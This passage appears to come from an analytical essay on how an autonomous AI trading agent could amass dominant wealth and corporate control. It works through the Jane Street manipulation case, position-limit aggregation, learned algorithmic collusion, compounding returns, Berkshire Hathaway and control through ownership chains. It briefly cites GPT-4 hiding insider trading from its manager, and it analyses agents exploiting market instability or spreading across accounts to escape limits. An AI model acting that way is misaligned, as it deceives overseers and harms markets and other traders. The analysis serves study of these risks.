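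The most profitable of these days was 17 January 2024. The Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares, opened about 3% lower after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Between 9:15 and 11:47, Jane Street bought roughly $510 million of the banks' shares and futures on them. It accounted for 15% to 25% of all purchases in most of these shares. Over the same period, it used options to build a position equivalent to a bet of about $3.8 billion on a fall in the index, 7.3 times its purchases. From 11:49 it sold almost everything it had bought that morning. The index closed near its low for the day, and Jane Street made about $86 million on its options.

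According to SEBI, the morning purchases held the index up so that people who traded only options would overpay for bets on a rise and sell bets on a fall too cheaply. Some 1.6 million people and firms traded options on the index that day, and turnover in those options was 353 times turnover in the underlying shares. Jane Street allegedly followed this pattern on 15 of the days. On the other six, it allegedly traded heavily towards the close to push the index in the direction that favoured its expiring options.

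Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reported that Jane Street denied manipulation before India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026. The firm had told its staff in July 2025 that the trades were basic index arbitrage. If option prices imply an index level of 47,200 while the shares in the index cost 47,000, a firm can sell the index through options, buy the shares, and profit when the two prices meet. This is legal and makes prices more consistent.

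SEBI's main objection is that the two sides of the trade differed too much in size. In pure arbitrage, the shares bought should roughly balance the index sold, but on 17 January the shares covered only about one seventh of the options position. The rest was a bet that the index would fall. SEBI also points out that the trades in shares and futures lost about $23 million over the 15 days, and it sees no reason to keep making them except to move the index. This second argument is less convincing, because one side of an arbitrage often loses money while the other gains more.

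Some of SEBI's evidence on prices is weak too. SEBI measured Jane Street's influence by adding up every small price change between one trade and the next. By this method, the firm's purchases pushed ICICI Bank shares up by 1,653 rupees and everyone else's trades pushed them down by 1,659, though each share cost about 990 rupees. The method counts price rises that reversed within moments, so it shows that Jane Street bought aggressively but not how far the firm moved the price.

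The square-root law gives a more plausible figure. Jane Street's purchases came to about 6% of the day's trading in the shares and their futures, which should move prices by about a quarter of their daily volatility. If that volatility was 1.5%, the purchases would have raised the index by nearly 0.4%. On a $3.8 billion position, that is about $14 million, or one sixth of the day's $86 million profit. The estimate is rough, and SEBI notes that the index rose 1.3% in the first eight minutes, while Jane Street was buying. Still, the estimate suggests that most of the profit may have come from a correct bet on a falling market, though SEBI counted all of it as unlawful. If Jane Street bought the shares to gain even $14 million this way, that would still be manipulation.

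SEBI let the firm trade again on 21 July 2025, after it had deposited the money, according to Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*. The firm then went to the tribunal to get documents it says it needs for its defence. These include records of two reviews from late 2024, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, which reportedly found no evidence of manipulation. Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* reports that the reviews covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months that SEBI later examined. SEBI says it has to share only what it relied on. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. It has not yet ruled on whether the trades were manipulation.

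India tightened its limits without waiting for that ruling. In February 2025 the stock exchange had already written to Jane Street, advising it to "refrain from taking large open positions", and the trades that SEBI found most provocative came three months later. Since October 2025, SEBI has capped each trader's net intraday position in options on an index at 50 billion rupees, or about $590 million. Jane Street's position on 17 January 2024 was more than six times as large. A position of that size would now break the rule even if the firm could prove that every trade was honest arbitrage.

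### One agent with many accounts

An agent might try to avoid such limits by spreading its positions over many accounts. An early case on this involved the Hunts. In 1977 the two brothers and several of their relatives together held futures on more than 20 million bushels of soybeans, when the limit for one trader was 3 million. They said each had traded separately, but in CFTC v. Hunt (1979) a federal appeals court found that they had acted together and counted them as one trader.

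Under the CFTC's present rules, a person must add together all positions whose trading he controls or in which he owns at least 10%. Positions of people who act under an express or implied agreement also count as one. Companies that have the same owner but trade independently can be exempt, but one condition is that they use separately developed trading systems. Two subsidiaries that run copies of the same agent would probably fail this condition. Another part of the rule covers anyone who controls several accounts with substantially identical strategies, although CFTC staff have said since 2017 that they would apply it only to people who use such accounts to deliberately evade the limits.

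The American rule on 5% shareholdings similarly counts the shares a person has the power to vote or sell, whoever owns them, and treats people who act together as a group. SEBI also treated four Jane Street companies in India, Singapore and Hong Kong as one trader, partly because the firm had said they acted collectively under managers abroad.

| Who runs the agent | Futures limits | Disclosure at 5% of a company |
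|---|---|---|
| One company, in 100 accounts of its own | One trader | One holder |
| One company, for 100 clients who leave all decisions to it | One trader | One holder |
| Two subsidiaries of one parent, each with a copy | Probably one trader | Usually one holder |
| 100 unrelated companies that agree to trade together | One trader | One group |
| 100 unrelated companies, each with a copy and no contact | Probably 100 traders | Probably 100 holders |

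The last arrangement is the hardest for the law to deal with. Copies of one model that read the same news will tend to buy the same things at the same time, as 1,544 memecoin agents did within an hour in the trial described earlier. Together they could affect a market as one huge trader would, even though their owners have agreed on nothing and no single person controls the accounts. The copies might also hold back from competing with one another because each can predict what the others will do. It is unclear whether this is an implied agreement, because the rules cover agreements between persons and a program is not a person.

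### Collusion without an agreement

Unrelated trading programs may learn to act together. Suppose two traders both know that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy between them. Assume they pay the final price for all their shares. If each buys the amount that is best for himself given what the other buys, each takes 3,333 shares. The price rises by $6.67, which leaves a profit of $3.33 a share. Both would earn more if they both bought less.

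| | Shares bought by each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | $11,111 |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | $12,500 |
| One holds back, the other cheats | 2,500 and 3,750 | $9,375 and $14,063 |

The cheat gains $1,563 once. If the other trader responds by competing from then on, the cheat loses $1,389 in every later round, so two rounds of punishment make cheating a mistake for any reasonably patient trader. With more traders, there is more to gain from restraint. Ten traders together earn about $8,300 a round if they compete and $25,000 if they hold back.

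Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether trading programs would discover this by themselves. In a simulated market, programs that learn by trial and error learned to hold back without communicating or being told to collude. Hall notes in his speech for the Bank of England that their profits came close to those of a perfect cartel in some conditions. Knowledge at Wharton describes two ways this happened. In the first, the programs learned to watch the price for signs that somebody was trading too much and to punish it by trading aggressively. This worked only when there were not too many informed traders and prices were not already very accurate. In the second, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity", the programs became too cautious because they had all learned the same wrong lesson from their losses. They all bought too little without punishing one another, even where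 prices were accurate.

Both kinds of collusion make prices less informative. In the two-trader example, competition moves the price two thirds of the way to the true value, while restraint moves it only halfway. American antitrust law generally punishes agreements, so programs that merely learn to hold back may break no law. An agent that holds back also tells no lies, so it would pass the narrow test of honesty. But the traders who sell to it get a worse price than they would in a competitive market.

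The simulated programs are much simpler than the agents of 2026, and they learned over a huge number of rounds in an unchanging market. The best evidence from real markets comes from retail rather than exchanges. A study of German petrol stations found that profit margins rose where neighbouring stations had all adopted pricing software, though only after some time.

Other simulations suggest that many learning agents may reduce one another's profits instead. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) used a more advanced learning method in a market modelled on ten American shares. The programs could not react to one another's past trades, so they could not punish one another. A single program learned to trade almost as well as a perfectly rational investor would. When there were many, each one's experiments moved prices at random, and profits fell below the rational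 level because the others could not tell these movements from useful signals. The programs also failed to cut back their trading enough as they grew richer, so the price impact of their own orders cost them more than it should have. This is a serious mistake for an agent on its way to dominance, since price impact is what limits its profits.

### Learning to profit from instability

Hall's speech describes a danger that would remain even if every agent traded alone. He imagines two trading agents, Val and Flo. Val works out what assets are worth and buys the underpriced ones. Flo tries to predict what other traders are about to do, including those whom lenders or risk limits will force to sell.

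Val makes prices more accurate in normal times. Hall worries that successful agents like Val would drive out other traders and come to resemble one another. As their profits shrank, they would borrow more, and a shock none of them had foreseen would hit them all at once. He compares this to LTCM in 1998.

Flo could do more direct harm. A heavily leveraged fund like LTCM must sell much of its holdings after even a small fall in prices. An agent that knows this can sell first, wait for the forced sales to push prices down much further, and buy back at the lower price. It would make even more money if it caused the first fall itself. Hall thinks that an agent trained only to maximise profit might learn that unstable markets offer the best opportunities, and then make shocks larger. Nobody would notice on ordinary days, because the behaviour would appear only when a shock came.

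A person who deliberately sets off such a fall to profit from it is probably manipulating the market, while one who merely expects the fall and sells early is probably not. Their orders may look the same and differ only in purpose, which is very hard to determine by inspecting a neural network. Position limits again partly avoid this problem, since an agent with a small position has less to gain from a crash and less power to start one.

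Hall proposes that firms test agents in simulated markets alongside other agents, give them strict loss limits, and keep a person in charge who can switch them off. He also suggests training agents on the regulators' rule book, as Anthropic trains models to follow a written constitution, and repeating the training so that they do not forget it. Stress tests, he says, should look for hidden tendencies to make shocks worse and check whether an agent values obeying the rules or only avoids getting caught, a distinction that mattered when GPT-4 hid its insider trading from its manager.

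He presented this in May 2024 as a thought experiment about future systems, and said he saw nothing like it in markets at the time. A Dutch survey he cites had found that trading firms mostly used simple statistical models and avoided neural networks for such decisions. The agents tested in 2025 and 2026 traded too badly and with too little money to do what he feared. By contrast, an agent that directed even 1% of the world's wealth could cause a 1% fall in many markets by selling what it owned.

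## Capital in the 22nd Century: returns greater than growth

An agent cannot keep growing its wealth by trading alone, because its own orders move prices against it and other traders have only so much to lose. Once its trading profit stops growing with its capital, the agent has to invest any further wealth in long-term holdings of companies, land and machines. Its share of total wealth then depends on what those assets return, how much of the return it reinvests, and how fast everyone else's wealth grows.

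Thomas Piketty made the best-known argument about returns and growth in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an economy in which machines can do all the work. They wrote mainly about human dynasties, but their reasoning applies at least as well to an AI agent that reinvests everything it earns.

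### Piketty and the third hammer

Piketty argued that rich families save more of their income than poor ones and earn higher returns, so wealth becomes more concentrated from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir breaks up the fortunes. He gave the example of American university endowments, where the larger ones earned more from 1980 to 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Mankiw (2014), in *Why Inheritance Is Not a Problem*, describes the future Piketty expected as one of slow growth and high returns to capital. Economists often shorten this to r > g, where r is the return on capital and g is the growth rate of the economy.

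The standard objection is that accumulating capital lowers its return. A worker gets little use out of a third hammer. When hammers are plentiful relative to workers, the rent on a hammer falls and wages rise, so the owners' advantage shrinks.

Mankiw (2022) estimates the size of this effect with a standard growth model, in which the long-run real interest rate is

r = α(n + g + δ)/s − δ.

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, n is population growth, g is the growth of output per worker, δ is the yearly depreciation of capital and s is the share of income saved. He uses α = 1/3, n = 1%, g = 2%, δ = 5% and s = 24%. With these values, the interest rate is 6.1% and the economy grows by 3% a year. Starting from a saving rate of 24%, one extra percentage point of saving lowers the interest rate by about 0.46 points. If everyone saved 30%, the interest rate would fall to 3.9%. If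 they saved a third of their income, it would fall to 3% and equal the growth rate.

### Complements and substitutes

How quickly the return falls depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Suppose 100 machines and 100 workers produce $100 of goods. The machines' owners receive $33 and the workers receive $67. The owners then double the number of machines.

| | Output | Owners receive | Workers receive | Income per machine |
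|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | $33 | $67 | $0.33 |
| Doubled, gross complements | $120 | $24 | $96 | $0.12 |
| Doubled, gross substitutes | $130 | $54 | $76 | $0.27 |
| Doubled, perfect substitutes | $133 | $67 | $67 | $0.33 |

Capital and labour are gross complements if the owners' share of income falls as machines become more plentiful, and gross substitutes if it rises. They are complements when the elasticity of substitution is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. The elasticity measures how strongly firms shift between the two when their relative price changes. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines and firms respond by using 0.5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5, as in the second row; in the third row it is 2.

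The evidence so far suggests that capital and labour are complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. In rich countries, capital owners have historically received between 20% and 40% of income, even though capital per worker has grown enormously.

This objection helps explain why workers have not become poor, but it is a weaker argument against the rise of a dominant owner. Even when machines need workers, an owner who saves more than other owners ends up with a larger share of the machines, though each machine earns less. Workers slow such an owner down by saving part of their rising wages and buying assets of their own.

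### Ownership after full automation

Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, but producing the things they value would no longer require their labor. Additional machines would remain useful because other machines could build, run and repair them. Capital owners' share of income would approach 100%.

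Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly ordinary houses, which would gain little from automation.

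If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, income inequality would settle at a fixed level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95 as an example, compared with the highest on record for any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. But if some owners persistently save or earn more than the rest, inequality keeps growing, because higher wages and lower returns no longer correct it.

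Today, if a family squanders its money, the children can rebuild by saving from their wages, but after full automation they could hardly ever recover. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich people to use more trusts that prevent heirs from spending the capital. They add that AI agents may find it much easier than people to commit to such a policy.

Attitudes to risk matter too. If everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, those who bet roughly as Kelly's rule recommends will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. Blume and Easley's model market has a similar result, but here the winners don't need better forecasts.

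### Companies that outsiders cannot buy

According to Trammell and Patel, large investors can earn more partly because they can buy into private companies. Much of each year's economic growth comes from small new firms that expand very quickly, usually before they sell shares to the public. Founders, early employees and private investors receive most of the gain.

The share of American corporate capital held by private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. Trammell and Patel, like other economists, attribute this mainly to the growing importance of intangible assets such as proprietary technology. Outsiders find these assets hard to value, and a company that explains its technology publicly may help its competitors. A large investor can afford to study the company in private, but a small investor who can't will offer less for its shares.

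These figures are good evidence that more capital has moved out of public view, but weaker evidence that it earns more there. They compare the value of private companies' shares with the assets of all non-financial companies, so higher share valuations could account for some of the rise. Private investors may also need a higher return just to offset greater risk and shares that are hard to sell. Small investors can get indirect access through listed companies, as Amazon's shareholders did when Amazon invested in Anthropic. AI could widen that access by making private companies easier to value, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap in returns will disappear.

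### How fast a share grows

For an owner who lives off investments, the growth rate of the owner's wealth share is approximately

saving rate × return × (1 − tax rate) − growth of everyone else's wealth.

The saving rate here is the fraction of the after-tax return that the owner reinvests. Suppose assets return 10% a year and everyone else's wealth grows at 7%.

| Saving rate | Tax on returns | Growth of the owner's wealth | Effect on the owner's share |
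|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 10% | doubles in 23 years |
| 90% | none | 9% | doubles in 35 years |
| 70% | none | 7% | stays constant |
| 100% | 30% | 7% | stays constant |
| 90% | 30% | 6.3% | halves in 99 years |

A return greater than growth is therefore enough only if the owner reinvests more than 70% of it. That threshold is the growth rate divided by the return.

This route is also slow. If returns exceed growth by 3 percentage points, going from 1% of the world's wealth to 10% takes about 80 years. Once an agent had about $850 billion, growing at 44% a year would require all the world's trading revenue. If it stopped trading at that point and reinvested everything at a 10% return, it would need another 140 years to reach a 10% share.

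Full automation could shorten the time the agent's share of wealth takes to double, because other people would no longer have wages to save. Suppose their wealth grows by 7% a year, with 5 points from reinvested returns and 2 points from saved wages. Without wages, it grows by only 5%, and the agent's share doubles in 14 years instead of 23.

Faster growth also makes differences in saving matter more. A researcher interviewed in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* estimates that an economy with free machine labour could roughly double every year. Suppose everyone earns the same return, and an agent reinvests all of it while other people reinvest 90%. The agent's wealth then grows faster than theirs by a tenth of the return each year. At a 10% return, its wealth takes 69 years to double relative to theirs. If other people's wealth doubles every year, the return must be about 77%,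 and the same relative doubling takes nine years.

### An owner that never spends or dies

In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) explain why human fortunes rarely compound for so long. In their model, households build up wealth until a random "dissipation shock" takes all of it. The shock might be a failed business, a death without a bequest or an heir who spends everything. Fortunes that avoid these shocks grow faster than the average, so a few become extremely large. In the simplest version, inequality at the top depends on the growth rate of surviving fortunes divided by the yearly chance of losing everything.

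For example, suppose surviving fortunes grow by 2% a year while average wealth stays constant, each fortune has a 4% chance of disappearing in any year, and all workers earn the same wage. The ratio is then 0.5, and the richest 1% receive 10% of all income. If surviving fortunes grow by 2.6% instead, the richest 1% receive 20%.

Automation increases inequality in Moll and colleagues' model by raising the return on wealth. In an extended version with growth, they measure how far the return to investors exceeds the level that would keep their wealth growing as fast as the economy. If investors reinvest everything, this gap is the return minus the economy's growth rate, or r − g. They estimate that the gap has risen by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points in the United States since 1980. The return on safe assets fell over the same decades, but the return on business capital rose, and investors who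 borrowed cheaply to own businesses benefited from both changes. The estimates do not prove that automation was responsible, because higher profit margins or lower taxes on capital would have the same effect on top wealth in the model.

An agent that consumes nothing and never dies is the limiting case, since it reinvests its whole return and has no heirs to waste the money. With a 4% yearly chance of ruin, a fortune has only about a 4% chance of surviving the 80 years it needs to grow from 1% to 10% of the world's wealth. Reducing the yearly risk to 0.5% would raise the chance of survival to about 67%. The agent could hardly reduce the risk to zero, since it might still go broke through borrowing, as LTCM did, or lose its wealth to war or confiscation.

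The agent's legal owner also has to leave the returns invested. A company or trust may do this more reliably than a person, but some legal forms don't allow it. American charitable foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. With a 10% return and 7% growth elsewhere, a foundation's share would shrink by about 2% a year. Trammell and Patel note that foundations can largely avoid this rule, and that the minimum would hardly matter if returns were many times higher than 5%.

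*The Preference for Wealth and Inequality* models people who want wealth for its own sake, as such an agent would. In the model, inequality tends to rise whenever the interest rate exceeds growth, and the economy moves towards an extreme concentration of wealth. By the time it gets there, so much capital has accumulated that the interest rate has fallen to the growth rate. Wages are high and ordinary households consume as much as the economy can sustain, though they own very little. Falling returns therefore protect workers' living standards but don't stop a few owners from holding nearly all the wealth.

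### Would a tax stop it?

The 30% tax stops the agent only if other people's wealth keeps growing at 7%. If they paid the same tax and the government spent the money, their wealth would grow more slowly too. Trammell and Patel therefore propose a tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes, coordinated between governments because owners can move their investment elsewhere. An owner with equal capital in two countries could reinvest only in the one with lower taxes. Having twice as much capital there as in the other country would take around a decade at a return of 5%, and no more than a year at a return of 100%.

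*Capital in the 22nd Century* also favours inheritance taxes and suggests a minimum spending rate. Inheritance taxes would not affect an owner that never dies, and capital gains taxes may not do much either if they are due only when the owner sells. A minimum spending rate would prevent an agent from reinvesting everything, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Dos Capital* that spending is hard to define and that the rule could cause enormous waste.

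In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) questions who would ultimately pay a tax on capital. Albrecht assumes that savers require a certain return after tax and otherwise spend their money. A tax then reduces the amount of capital until the return before tax has risen enough to compensate them. Assets would have to return 14.3% to leave 10% after a 30% tax. The agent's share would still double every 23 years, and workers would pay the tax through lower wages.

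This objection is strongest while the agent is small and other savers determine the return. An agent that reinvests regardless of the return does not cut back when the government taxes that return. Once such an agent owned much of the world's capital, the tax would reduce investment less, and the agent would bear more of the burden.

### Whose property, and what kind?

Albrecht also doubts that the owners' share of income will reach 100%. The progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers require a 3% return, a new machine must produce at least 33% of its cost every year. Capital can grow without limit only if the return before depreciation stays above that level as capital accumulates. Otherwise, accumulation eventually stops, perhaps with owners receiving 70% or 80% of income and workers the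 rest.

That is a serious objection to the claim that labour's share will vanish. But even if workers receive 30% of income, a patient agent could still become a dominant owner, though workers' savings would slow its rise.

Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, calling it "basic math", but rejects the premises. He asks why people would remain the main owners of capital. In such a world, AI systems told to maximise returns would earn the best returns. If the law let those systems own property, they would end up with all the capital. Even if it did not, people who wanted high returns would have a strong reason to let AI agents direct their wealth.

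He also doubts that anyone would respect property rights on this scale. If voters kept control, he expects they would tax extreme fortunes heavily or confiscate them. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it implausible that such capable machines would still be governed by the property laws of 2025. This objection is particularly hard to overcome for an honest agent, which could not hide assets or resist lawful confiscation and so could keep its wealth only as long as governments allowed it to.

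Owners can also lose their position when the most valuable kind of capital changes. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* gives the example of Europe's landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years industrialists had overtaken them. New wealth came from factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new firms. Diversifying would not fully solve this problem, because investors still cannot buy a share of every start-up. Staying rich is much easier than keeping a dominant share of wealth, so the aristocrats could lose their dominance even if, as some readers replied, their heirs are still rich on average.

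### What better forecasting adds

An agent needs no forecasting skill to overtake owners who spend more than it does. If it earns the same 10% return as they do and reinvests all of it, its share of wealth doubles in 23 years. If better forecasts raise its return to 12%, its share doubles in 14 years. Better forecasts can also make up for spending. An owner who reinvests only 70% of a 10% return never gains on the others, but one who reinvests 70% of a 12% return doubles their share in about 50 years.

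Trammell and Patel expect this advantage to fade, because everyone with the same budget will be able to buy the same AI advice. They accept that an "automated Jane Street" might do better for a while with private knowledge, but they think this knowledge will become less relevant as the world changes. However, people with larger budgets could still buy better advice.

The value of that advice grows with the sum invested. Best and Dogra (2023), in *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, point out that an investor can use the same plan for a second million dollars as for the first. If full-time research adds 5 percentage points to the yearly return, it earns an extra $50 million on $1 billion but only $500 on $10,000. In their model, people who differ only in their initial wealth end up divided into a small group that owns all the capital and a majority that owns none.

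Making good returns easier for everyone to get can increase this inequality in the long run. Suppose someone could earn $50,000 a year in a job. If full-time research adds 5 percentage points to their annual return, it pays better than the job once they have more than $1 million. If research adds only half a point, they need more than $10 million, so fewer people can justify doing it. This result depends on research taking up a person's working time, so cheap AI advice could weaken it.

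The evidence that rich people earn higher returns because they know more is mixed. Best and Dogra cite Norwegian data in which richer households earn higher returns even within the same class of assets, which is consistent with better information. In Swedish data, richer households earn higher returns mostly because they take more risk.

Forecasting is probably most useful to a long-term owner when the main form of capital changes, as it did during the Industrial Revolution. An owner who reinvested all their rent in farmland would have fallen behind, while one who foresaw the importance of railways could have moved their money in time.

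The extra return still becomes harder to earn as the agent grows. An extra 2 percentage points a year on 1% of the world's wealth is about $100 billion, more than a quarter of what all the banks and trading firms took in from trading in 2025. The same extra return on 10% of the world's wealth is about $1 trillion. If the agent owned half of all wealth and earned 12% when the average return was 10%, everyone else would earn 8% on average.

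## Berkshire Hathaway: from investment wealth to corporate control

An agent that moved its wealth from trading into long-term shareholdings would control companies only if its shares carried enough votes. Berkshire Hathaway is the best-known case of an investor turning wealth into that kind of control. Warren Buffett took control of it in 1965, when it was a struggling textile maker, and ran it until the end of 2025. It now owns a railway, several insurers, utilities and dozens of manufacturers and shops.

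### Sixty years of compounding

Berkshire's shares gained 19.7% a year from 1965 to 2025, according to *Warren Buffett's 2025 Shareholder Letter*, which Buffett's successor, Greg Abel, wrote for the latest annual report. IBTimes UK's *Buffett Dies 11 Months After Handing Berkshire's CEO Job to Longtime Deputy* (2026) puts the S&P 500's return over the same period at 10.5% a year. Berkshire's rate is close to Thorp's, but Berkshire sustained it for twice as long and with far more money. The company was worth $1.21 trillion in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Berkshire ramps up buybacks under new CEO Greg Abel* (2026). That is about 120 times Medallion's capital but only 0.23% of the household wealth in UBS's report.

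The average hides a steep decline, which appears when the yearly gains in Abel's letter are compounded over shorter periods.

| Period | Gain per year | $1 became |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1985 | 28% | $200 |
| 1986–2005 | 20% | $36 |
| 2006–2025 | 11% | $8.50 |

Over the last twenty years, Berkshire has done about as well as the S&P 500. Buffett had long predicted something like this. In his letter for 1994, he called a fat wallet the enemy of superior investment results. In 1999 he said he could make 50% a year with only $1 million to invest. In early 2024 he told shareholders that they had no prospect of "eye-popping performance". Abel writes that at Berkshire's scale "the math of compounding works against us".

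A recent purchase shows why. In January 2026 Berkshire bought the chemicals maker OxyChem for about $9.4 billion, according to Libnanews' *Berkshire après Buffett* (2026). If OxyChem turned out to be worth twice that, the gain would add less than 1% to Berkshire's value. Berkshire also had $356.9 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, partly because Buffett had struggled to find things to buy. Another probable cause of the decline is that Berkshire owned few of the technology companies that led the market in those years.

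Berkshire has retained its profits, paying no dividend since 1967, and has lost most of its lead over the market. Renaissance's Medallion fund maintained its high returns while paying out its profits.

### Money from policyholders

Insurance supplied much of Berkshire's capital. Customers pay premiums upfront, but the insurer may not pay their claims for years and can invest the money, called float, in the meantime. Berkshire had $176 billion of float at the end of 2025, twice as much as ten years earlier.

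Float costs nothing if premiums cover claims and expenses. In Berkshire's property and casualty insurance, claims and expenses came to 87.1% of premiums in 2025. Over twenty years they averaged 92.2%, so customers have in effect paid Berkshire about 8 cents per dollar of premium to hold their money.

Suppose an investor has $100 of her own and $70 of float that costs her nothing. If she earns 10% on the whole $170, she makes 17% on her own money. Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen, in the paper on Buffett that Shiller cites, estimated that Berkshire's leverage averaged about this ratio, 1.7 to 1. Policyholders can claim only for insured losses such as fires, crashes and storms, so unlike the lenders to LTCM and Archegos, they cannot demand their money back because share prices have fallen.

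An agent's owner would need insurance licences and a great many customers to copy this. Regulators also restrict what insurers may pay to their parent company. In 2025 Berkshire's insurers could pay their parent up to $31 billion without special permission, and they paid $29 billion. Float alone would not raise an agent's share of wealth either, since Berkshire's float has grown by about 7% a year, no faster than the world's wealth.

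### From shares to whole companies

Berkshire owns small parts of some companies and the whole of others, and the sums involved say little about how much control it has.

| Company | Berkshire's share | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 1.6% | $62.0 billion |
| American Express | 22.1% | $56.1 billion |
| Coca-Cola | 9.3% | $28.0 billion |
| Mitsubishi Corporation | 10.8% | $9.2 billion |
| BNSF (railway) | 100% | $34.5 billion when bought in 2010 |
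| Precision Castparts (aircraft parts) | 100% | $32.1 billion when bought in 2016 |

Berkshire's Apple shares are worth more than it paid for either of the last two companies, but they carry only 1.6% of Apple's votes. As BNSF's sole owner, Berkshire received $4.4 billion in dividends from it in 2025 and could spend the money on anything.

Berkshire has often held a minority stake before buying a whole business. It already owned more than a fifth of BNSF when it offered $100 a share for the rest, about 30% above the market price, and it got to know OxyChem by investing in its parent, Occidental Petroleum. But minority stakes can leave a large investor without much say. Berkshire first bought into the truck-stop chain Pilot in 2017, but its contract did not let it manage the company until 2023. Abel calls this a mistake that "will not happen again". He is also disappointed with Berkshire's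 large stake in the food company Kraft Heinz. Fortune's *Berkshire's Greg Abel admits Warren is obviously a very hard act* (2026) reports that Berkshire wrote down that stake and its Occidental shares by $4.5 billion.

Berkshire uses little of the control it has. Its head office decides where the profits of its 51 non-insurance businesses go but sets no targets for their managers. An agent that could run many copies of itself might supervise every company it owned far more closely, which could help or harm those companies.

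### Why less than half is often enough

Shareholders elect a company's board, and the board appoints the chief executive. In most companies each share has one vote, so a holder of more than half the shares can choose the whole board. A smaller stake is often enough, because many shareholders don't vote and the rest rarely all agree.

If an agent owns 20% of a company and the other shareholders vote 70% of their shares, 20 + 56 = 76 votes are cast for every 100 shares, and a majority takes just over 38. The agent already has 20, so it needs just over 18 of the other 56 votes, or about a third.

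The power of a block of shares also depends on how the other shares are divided. *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2020) measures this with an index from voting theory. The index assumes that shareholders join a proposal one at a time in random order, and defines a shareholder's power as the chance that his shares take it past half. If three people own 40%, 30% and 30%, any two of them can outvote the third, so each has one third of the power, and the largest gains nothing from his extra 10%. If thousands of small shareholders own the other 60% instead, the large shareholder is decisive whenever those who joined before him hold between 10% and 50% of the shares. That range covers 40 of the 60 percentage points, so he has two thirds of the power.

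Many companies look like the second case. A study of listed companies around the world in 2012, cited by Mizuno and colleagues, found that more than half had no shareholder with over 20% of the votes.

This means an agent could become dominant with less money than a comparison of wealth suggests. An agent with 1% of the world's wealth could buy 20% of companies worth $25 trillion in total. It would control them all only if nobody organised the other shareholders against it, and they would have more reason to organise as the agent grew.

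### Chains and unequal votes

An agent needs less money to control a company if it buys through a chain of other companies. Suppose it wants to control a mine worth $10 billion. Company C's only asset is 51% of the mine, so C is worth $5.1 billion. Company B's only asset is 51% of C, so B is worth about $2.6 billion. The agent buys 51% of B for $1.33 billion. It can now choose B's board, which chooses C's board, which chooses the mine's. The agent has paid for 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 13.3% of the mine's capital, and other shareholders have supplied the remaining $8.67 billion.

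If 20% were enough at every level, the same control would cost 0.8% of the capital, or $80 million. But the agent's share of the mine's profits shrinks in the same proportion, so a chain increases the agent's power without helping its wealth compound. The law also partly protects outside shareholders from an owner who moves profits up the chain, and American companies usually pay tax on dividends at each level when they own less than 80% of the company below.

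A buyer can also search an existing ownership network for the least expensive set of purchases that brings a target company under control. *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, a review by Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), describes a 2017 method for doing this. For example, buying 51% of a $10 billion company directly costs $5.1 billion. If another company, worth $4 billion, already owns 30% of the target, the buyer can pay $2.04 billion for 51% of that company and $2.1 billion for 21% of the target, which saves almost $1 billion. An agent could run this search on every company whose owners are published. According to the review, the method exaggerates control where companies own shares in one another, because it may count the same votes more than once.

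Dual-class shares give some owners more votes per dollar. If a founder's shares have ten votes each and everyone else's have one, the founder keeps a majority with just over one eleventh of the shares. Berkshire also has two classes. A Class A share converts into 1,500 Class B shares, each with one ten-thousandth of the vote of a Class A share. The Rio Times' *Warren Buffett Dies at 96, Berkshire Says* (2026) reports that Buffett converted 6,150 Class A shares in November 2026 to give them to four foundations. The conversion left their value unchanged but eliminated 85% of their votes.

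### The network of 2007

In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) tried to measure who controls the world's multinational companies. They picked out 43,060 multinationals from a 2007 database of about 37 million companies and people, then traced everyone who owned part of these companies and everything the companies themselves owned. The resulting network had 600,508 members and about a million ownership links.

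They estimated control in two steps. Their main rule gave anyone with more than half of a company full control of it and everyone else none. They then added up the revenue that each owner controlled through chains, using

cᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ Cᵢⱼcⱼ,

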